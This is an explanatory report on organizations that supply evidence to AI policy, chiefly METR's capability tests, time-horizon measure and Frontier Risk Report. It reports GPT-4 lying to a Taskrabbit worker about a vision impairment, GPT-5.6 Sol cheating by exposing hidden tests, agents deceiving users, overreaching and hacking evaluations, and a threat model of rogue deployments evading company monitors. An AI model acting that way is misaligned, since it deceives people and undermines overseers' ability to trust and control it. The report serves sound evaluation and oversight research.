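# Organizations That Supply One Kind of Evidence to AI Policy: Model Tests, Trend Data and Polls

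## Five organizations and the field they joined

In 2022 and 2023, people who feared that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe founded several small organizations to supply evidence to governments, legislators and the public. Epoch AI collected data on how fast the technology was growing. ARC Evals, now called METR, and Apollo Research tested AI models for dangerous abilities and behavior. Palisade Research built demonstrations of harmful uses, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned polls of American voters.

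A single-service organization is founded to supply one kind of evidence, such as tests, trend data or polls, rather than general policy advice. The five organizations fit that description to different degrees. Their founders joined a field where the usual organization was a generalist strategy group, which researches the broad question of how society should handle advanced AI and produces mainly reports and arguments. Both kinds of organization want to reach policy customers, the officials, legislators and public bodies that use the evidence, whether or not they pay for it. Examples include the UK's research agency ARIA, which commissioned work on computing trends from Epoch AI, and the Dutch government, which only cited Epoch AI's work in a policy paper on generative AI.

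### The generalists

The best-known generalist group was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) says they worked on "big-picture questions for human civilization". Sandberg was one of those researchers, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. This warning applies more to his view of the institute's influence than to its dates and publications.

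In its early years, FHI mainly studied the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a Governance of AI Program, which became the institute's largest team.

Most of what FHI offered on AI policy was argument. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote a mathematical model of rival AI projects and found that winner-takes-all stakes can push developers to rush. Jeffrey Ding published a long report on China's AI capabilities in 2018. Other researchers proposed a "windfall clause", a mechanism for sharing the gains from advanced AI widely. Officials often heard these ideas directly from FHI researchers. According to Sandberg's list, the UK parliament invited eight FHI staff to present. Several junior researchers also took temporary government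 posts to advise on technology policy.

Some generalists did collect data. Katja Grace surveyed AI experts in 2017 and found that they expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the likely course and effects of advanced AI, published a follow-up survey in 2022, and another followed in 2023. The expected dates moved closer each time. Sandberg values such surveys as a record of what the field believes but doubts that they forecast well, because the experts agree on so little.

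Epoch AI grew out of a spare-time project by Jaime Sevilla and his friend Pablo Villalobos. Sevilla, who began a doctorate in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020, told Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, that he was surprised to find nobody systematically analyzing recent trends in machine learning. He and Villalobos started going through hundreds of papers and recording how much computing power and data each important model had needed.

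Oxford's philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Dafoe's program had left the university in 2021 and continues as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following year legislators and regulators came to deal with AI routinely. In the United States, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable, and ARC Evals responded in June 2023. By August, Senators Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck were all circulating AI proposals. Schumer convened a series of "Insight Forums" with technology executives. The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body with its own testing staff.

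Some of the new rules depended on quantities that few officials could have looked up a few years earlier. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, each set a level of training compute above which stricter requirements apply. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An official choosing such a level needs to know how many existing models exceed it, how many developers it would affect, and how soon ordinary progress will push many more models past it, information that a paper on race dynamics does not contain.

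Groups that do broad policy research also gained from the new interest as the specialists arrived. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* describes demand for the group's work as greater than ever, and applications to its main fellowship had grown more than a hundredfold in three years. ChatGPT's release cannot explain the founding of all five specialists, because Epoch AI existed seven months before it and ARC Evals also dates from 2022.

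### Who founded what

| Organization | Founders | Dates | Place | Parent or host | Main service at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Jaime Sevilla and six others | Began April 2022; announced June 2022 | Staff in several countries | Rethink Priorities | Data on AI trends |
| ARC Evals, now METR | Beth Barnes | Began 2022; announced its separation September 2023; became METR December 2023 | Berkeley, California | Alignment Research Center | Tests of what models can do |
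| Apollo Research | Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues | Announced May 2023 | London | Rethink Priorities | Tests for deception |
| AI Policy Institute | Daniel Colson | Launched August 2023 | New York | None | Polls of US voters |
| Palisade Research | Jeffrey Ladish | 2023 | Berkeley, California | None | Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities |

Epoch AI grew out of a volunteer group. Sevilla paused his doctorate and called for helpers, and the team published its findings on training compute in early 2022 to an enthusiastic reception. At a retreat that April, the members decided to form an organization and chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it publicly on 27 June. The other founders were Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. By the time of its *2022 impact report*, Epoch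 AI had 13 staff, many of them part-time, equivalent to nine full-time posts.

ARC Evals started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Beth Barnes, who had come from OpenAI, led the team. In March 2023 the team published an account of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. On 19 September it announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it took the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, as an independent nonprofit. METR's *Updates* describes 2023 as the team's first full year of operation.

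Hobbhahn was one of Epoch AI's founders and left to create Apollo Research, which announced itself on 29 May 2023. Both organizations began with Rethink Priorities, a California think tank, as their fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that takes a new project under its own legal status, so that the project can accept tax-deductible donations without first setting up its own charity. Rethink Priorities has also sponsored a more general policy group, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

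Ladish, who founded Palisade, had helped build the information security team at Anthropic. An early Palisade job advertisement lists a staff of three, one of them part-time. Palisade has close ties to the older groups. Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, listed as a senior researcher on Palisade's team page, is also acting director of AI Impacts, and in late 2024 Palisade shared an office with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk. Epoch AI also has such ties. Besiroglu had worked at FHI, and Heim combined his role at Epoch AI with a post at RAND, the large American policy research organization.

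Before AIPI, Colson co-founded a personal-assistant company and Reserve, a provider of financial services in countries with high inflation. He spent the rest of his earlier career researching sociology, military theory and catastrophic risk.

### Four kinds of evidence

A test, called an evaluation or "eval" in the field, scores a model on set tasks under set conditions. METR's tasks are things an AI agent might do on a computer, from small code edits to independent AI research. Apollo originally planned to split deception into the abilities it requires and to test for each one as well as for deception as a whole. Scores allow comparison between models, but they depend on the test conditions. Ladish told Filan, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, that skilled prompting and the right added software can get far more out of a model than a casual user sees. A low score may therefore reflect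 inadequate effort by the testers as much as the model's limits.

A demonstration shows that something can happen. In the same interview, Ladish described an AI system built by Palisade's team that hired one worker through the errand service Taskrabbit to fill balloons and take them to an address, and another to buy and deliver greeting cards. This showed that an AI system can pay people to act for it in the physical world, but not how often it would succeed or how much danger the ability adds. Ladish thought that, given five engineers and six months, a similar system could get Taskrabbit workers to build a bomb, but that anyone with those engineers could have them build a better bomb directly. He thought the exercise was useful because it gives people something concrete to reason from when they would otherwise get lost in abstract arguments about superintelligence.

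Epoch AI's founding product was a time series of training compute. Its researchers estimated the compute used to train more than 100 models from different years and ordered the estimates by date. The resulting chart shows how fast training compute has grown and whether a new model is above or below the trend. Forecasting from the chart requires the further assumption that whatever drove past growth will continue. Training compute is an input, so the series cannot by itself show what a finished model can do.

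For AIPI's first poll, the polling company YouGov asked 1,001 American voters about AI online between 18 and 21 July 2023. The answers show what voters fear and what they want from government, which matters to politicians, but not whether the fears are correct. Grace's surveys instead asked specialists to predict the technology itself.

These kinds of evidence can overlap. When testers repeat the same test on each new model, the scores form a time series, and Epoch AI now keeps a public dashboard of such series. A demonstration becomes a test once its makers run it many times and count the successes, which Ladish also wanted Palisade to do.

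### How well the label fits

A single-service organization supplies one kind of evidence and stays out of general policy advice. The five organizations depart from this definition in different ways.

In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla writes that the organization is not a policy think tank and makes no official policy recommendations, although it may point out what a given policy would do. It supplies several kinds of evidence. Besides the original data work, its staff now build benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), evaluate models, take on commissioned research and, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, run polls. The founders' launch post already included plans for forecasting models alongside the trend data.

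METR has kept closer to one kind of evidence. It says it has historically focused on what AI agents can do, and has more recently studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended and whether anyone could detect and contain them. But its staff were also early advocates of responsible scaling policies, under which a company ties its safeguards to the measured abilities of its models. They set out the case for these policies in September 2023, and many developers have since adopted such policies.

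Apollo planned from the start to do more than test models. In its launch announcement, it gave equal weight to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and promised to help lawmakers draft rules on audits. Testing was the part it meant to offer to outside parties, as an independent auditor of the leading AI companies' models.

Palisade has used demonstrations to persuade. In a talk, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (Volkov, 2025), its head of research, Dmitrii Volkov, summarized its work as building demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers. In job advertisements from late 2024, Palisade said its team believed that avoiding a loss of control to AI would take significant national and international coordination, and that it wanted demonstrations that would help convey "key messages on AI risk" to influential people. One of the jobs was for a policy lead,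 who would write recommendations for government.

AIPI fits least well. In its launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, it said it would measure and shape public opinion, recommend legislation, and press lawmakers to act. Before it published its first full set of results, it already held that government should take a cautious approach and rein in the most dangerous AI development. Polling set AIPI apart from other groups in Washington, and AIPI openly presented it in the release as a way to win lawmakers over to that position.

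## Tests of what models can do: ARC Evals and METR

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave ARC early access to several versions of the model. ARC's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested them for autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. OpenAI reported the results in the GPT-4 system card, its document on the model's risks and limits.

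### The GPT-4 test

A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that ran the commands the model wrote, returned the results, and let it delegate parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC tested whether this system, starting on a cloud server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The versions ARC tested could not do this. But ARC could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on this kind of task, and did not have the version OpenAI eventually released, which could take in longer texts.

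The most quoted episode in the system card came from one of these tasks, which was to get people to do simple jobs through services such as Taskrabbit. GPT-4 messaged a Taskrabbit worker asking for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

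GPT-4 could produce a suitable lie while working toward a goal ARC had set, and the lie worked on a real person. But this was a single exchange in a supervised test, so it does not show how often the model would lie or how often people would believe it. It is also weak evidence about replication, because ARC had made hiring people one of the tasks and the model still failed at replication overall.

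### Twelve tasks and four agents

Later in 2023, the team published its method and full results in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which divided autonomous replication into four abilities. The system must be able to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn that money into more computing power; install itself on new machines and improve itself there; and recognize when a strategy has failed and switch to another. The team did not require the system to break out of its developer's computers, because they wanted the definition to cover models that had already been leaked or stolen.

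They then chose 12 tasks that they considered easier than replication. An agent that could replicate in the real world should pass most or all of them, so an agent that fails most of them is probably far from being able to replicate. Passing all 12 would have been much weaker evidence that an agent could replicate. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. One of the hardest was to use a phishing email to steal the university login of a particular student, who had consented.

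An agent here is a language model combined with a scaffold, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and reports the results back to it. Kinniment and colleagues built two agents on the released GPT-4, one on a pre-release version and one on Anthropic's Claude. A human overseer watched each run, intercepted emails to real people and played the phishing victim. When a model refused on ethical grounds, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence agreeing to go ahead, because the test concerned ability, not willingness. One phishing run needed ten such replacements, about 6% of the agent's actions.

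Each of the four agents attempted all 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found the password, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

The failures were often basic. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe at length, the agent researched a different person with the target's name, built an unconvincing copy of the Harvard login page, and got stuck clicking the wrong element on a web-hosting site. Another agent, which had to make sure its own program would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the program down if the real one had been running on that machine.

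Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from capable of replication and that casual users of these models were very unlikely to get close. They did not extend this conclusion to future agents, or even to better agents built on the same models. Scaffolds could improve, and so could the models, through fine-tuning or greater size. They already had some evidence of improvement, since the released GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI's training in between had aimed to make it more helpful and harmless. A test of an early version can therefore understate what the publicly released version can do. This problem also applies to the system card's finding, because ARC had only early versions at that point.

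Such tests were also hard to use as a warning system, because nine successes in 48 runs don't show how soon a model might reach 40. Kinniment and colleagues suggested finding tasks on which performance improves continuously, and extrapolating from a larger set of them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR needed many more tasks for this, so in December 2023 it offered a bounty for ideas, specifications and working implementations of difficult ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluations between the GPT-4 and Claude tests of March 2023 and a report on GPT-4o in August 2024.

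METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the organization's best-known measure, the time horizon. The paper started from the observation that AI agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single step. If that is right, the length of a task is a reasonable measure of its difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long the agent works.

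Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the full method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six tasks, such as picking out which of four filenames is a shell script, take a person 30 seconds or less. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

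The researchers next paid skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they had no usable human timings, so they estimated the length themselves.

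Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Each agent has two fitted parameters, its time horizon h and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

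The same formula gives horizons at other success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold difference corresponds to a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. An agent with that β should succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, so an agent with a two-hour horizon will sometimes complete four-hour tasks and often fail at one-hour ones.

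A model can succeed consistently at some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently at others. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts new measurements, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

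Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The line implies that the horizon doubles every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because a suite with unusually easy tasks raises the estimate for every model and leaves the slope mostly unchanged.

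The chart spread far beyond METR's usual readers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The same article quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who described it as many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

### Comparing the trend with later models

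Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a central estimate of mid-2029. They added that the date would be around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and early 2025 continued. Measurements from late 2025 and early 2026 can be used to check the trend line.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later. Under the long-run trend, in which horizons double every 207 days, its horizon would have been 56 × 2^(273/207), or about 140 minutes. METR measured 289 minutes on the same tasks. The confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the seven-month trend.

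Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by then METR had revised its tasks. On the revised suite Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is 60 minutes, and the long-run trend predicts about 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's figure was about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The change of tasks cannot explain a gap of that size, since it moved the starting point by only 7%. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the original interval, gives only 4.2 hours. The result depends heavily on which period supplies the growth rate:

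| Doubling time | Models behind the estimate | Predicted horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 5.4 hours |
| 109 days | Since 2024, original tasks | 9 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024, revised tasks | 15 hours |

Forecasts based on the two shortest doubling times fall on either side of the measured 12 hours, but METR calculated those doubling times with models from later in 2025, so nobody could have used them at the start of that year. Someone who trusted the chart in early 2025 would have been right that growth was exponential but badly underestimated its speed.

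AI progress surprised people inside METR too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a staff member revisited forecasts for 2026 written on 14 January, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. A month later, the forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, described the revision of the suite. METR updated 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. It increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models. The top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

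The revision also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because estimates for weaker models fell and those for stronger models rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no strict rule for choosing them. People use the chart to forecast to the nearest year, so it is a considerable weakness that a reasonable change in the selection of tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth.

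Only five of the 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the other 26 relied on estimates. Long tasks matter most for the newest models, but they had the least human data.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models already succeeded at most of it. Of 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably, according to the staff member's post. To place the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model often fails, and few remained.

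With so little data at the top of the scale, small technical choices began to affect the results noticeably. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses an error in the regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting the curve. Fixing the error lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

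Cheating then made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. In one case the model submitted code that exposed a hidden set of tests. In another it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

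METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its own measurement contributed much less.

METR replaced the suite that autumn. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that would take a person about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If it had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onward, as in the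 earlier trend, it would have reached only about eight and a half hours by 20 November.

### Doubts about the curve

Statisticians and amateurs have reanalyzed METR's data, which it publishes along with its code. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and let the data determine the shape. He found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range a straight line fitted fairly well. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold gains.

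Models crossed the flat stretch in the two years between GPT-4, at about three and a half minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, so some of the apparent progress in that period probably required little improvement in ability. The flat stretch does not explain the rise from one hour to 12 over the following year, which lies entirely beyond it.

METR's calculation treats the human timings as exact. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for the small number of attempts per task, failed attempts and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but individual horizons were much less stable. Including failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

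That agrees with METR's own advice to trust the slope more than the individual points. ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that can't be checked with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster, those tasks would look shorter than they are. The error would grow as tasks got harder, so it would distort the doubling time as well.

METR has also responded to the suggestion that growth might soon level off into an S-shaped curve. It says that it has seen no slowing, and that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to fit an S-curve to the data, but it doesn't assure us that growth will continue.

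### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's original tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, also works best with automatic scoring. Models may therefore improve faster on METR's tasks than on work that a program can't grade.

Kwa and colleagues anticipated this objection and tested it in several ways. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved over time at a similar rate on both. The researchers also gave agents a few real tasks from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these as the code's maintainers did, and the agents'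 success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict.

METR therefore advises readers to read a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. By that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon might correspond to work that an experienced maintainer finishes in 3 to 12 minutes. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole rather than only checking whether it passes automatic tests. Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told MIT Technology Review that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways.

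In a randomized trial published in July 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

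The two results measure different things, though they look hard to reconcile given that the best models at the time had horizons of one to two hours. The time horizon compares an agent working alone on a self-contained problem with a newcomer. The trial studied developers who had often worked on the same code for years, and whose output had to meet a project's standards for documentation and style as well as function. Such developers have the least to gain from an assistant with a newcomer's knowledge. The trial was also small and covered the tools of early 2025. It is a poor guide to what developers gain from the models of late 2026, but its finding about self-assessment is still important because many claims about AI and productivity rest on asking people how much faster they feel.

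METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do unaided, which removed the cases where AI probably helped most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but considered the new data weak evidence of how much.

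The November update took a different approach to realism by testing agents on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised by these results. He welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

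Figures from AI companies also suggest a gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared popular extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use in their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR did not measure these extrapolated horizons. They were converted into METR's units from models' scores on a different index, and the conversion may explain some of the gap. Part of the gap is also to be expected from METR's own comparison of contractors and maintainers, because a company's staff know their own systems.

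METR has since tried another way of measuring how much AI speeds up research. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant eight hours to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. They randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the design avoids the reluctance to work without one that spoiled the repeat of the developer trial, but it does not show how either group would have compared with people working without AI. The task is also, again, one whose result a computer can check.

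## Assessments made inside AI companies

METR tested GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Sol shortly before OpenAI released them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued against relying on tests timed to a model's release. Testing before sale makes sense for cars, toys and medicines because they mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Employees could misuse a model that nobody outside knows about. AI agents working for the company could pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers.

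A test just before release comes too late for any of these. Some of the danger is also hard to reverse. A company can stop misuse by withdrawing a model from its public service, but someone can steal the weights any time after training. METR wanted companies to test models at least before widespread internal use, forecast what their next models would be able to do, monitor their own agents, and tell the public how they manage these risks. METR still thought pre-deployment evaluation was probably necessary, because such testing can prevent harm by outside users.

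If the danger begins inside the company, an assessor needs to know which models staff use, what those models are allowed to do, and who monitors them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, set out a plan for an industry-wide assessment of the near-term risk of losing control of AI.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, was the first result. It covered 16 February to 16 March, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company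 decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

METR mainly asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This requires less than the autonomous replication that METR looked for in GPT-4, because rogue agents could run on the company's own machines and would not have to earn money or rent computers. METR organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

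To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions, all of which they would need to stay hidden from their own developer.

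The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR took them from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly exceeded what the user wanted (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deceptiveness). In some runs that had looked successful, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to finish the tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

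The 44 incidents do not give a rate of misbehavior, because nobody knows how many agent runs they came from. A company that looks harder for incidents and reports them more candidly will also contribute more of them. The incidents are better evidence of the kinds of things agents do. But cheating on a task is different from wanting to run unsupervised, and METR's finding on motive depends on the idea that an agent might start a rogue deployment to get a task done.

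On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that reads their reasoning would probably work. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. In separate exercises, METR staff tested internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities at both.

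METR concluded that internal agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

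### What the companies could withhold

The companies had no right to approve the public report, so none of them could block or soften its overall conclusion. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. The companies received a draft one week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

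METR also disclosed several terms that favored the companies. Any participant could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the release of its non-public information. A company could therefore have left because it disliked METR's private report on it. If five companies had started and the one with the worst monitoring had withdrawn, the results from the other four would have made the industry look safer than it was, and readers would not have known that a fifth had taken part.

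METR says on its website that it has also piloted frontier risk assessments with Amazon, which is not among the four companies in the report. That may have been a separate pilot, and Amazon's absence is not evidence that it withdrew, but the terms prevent outsiders from finding out. Selection also happened before the exercise began. Only four of the eight companies on METR's February 2025 list of companies with frontier safety policies appear in the report.

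Participants could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. METR promised to flag a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgment. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that METR had no important hidden reason to doubt its conclusions, but they have less evidence to check them against.

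METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful researchers often drop claims they cannot defend, but METR linked this choice to its need for good working relationships with the companies. The lack of criticism on some point is therefore only weak evidence that a company did well. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a legislator cannot learn from the report which of the four is the most careful.

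Asking METR's staff would not fill these gaps, because the confidentiality policy that METR described in February 2026 allows them to comment on AI developers only on the basis of public information. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something counts as a slip, because people could then work out by elimination what it does have access to.

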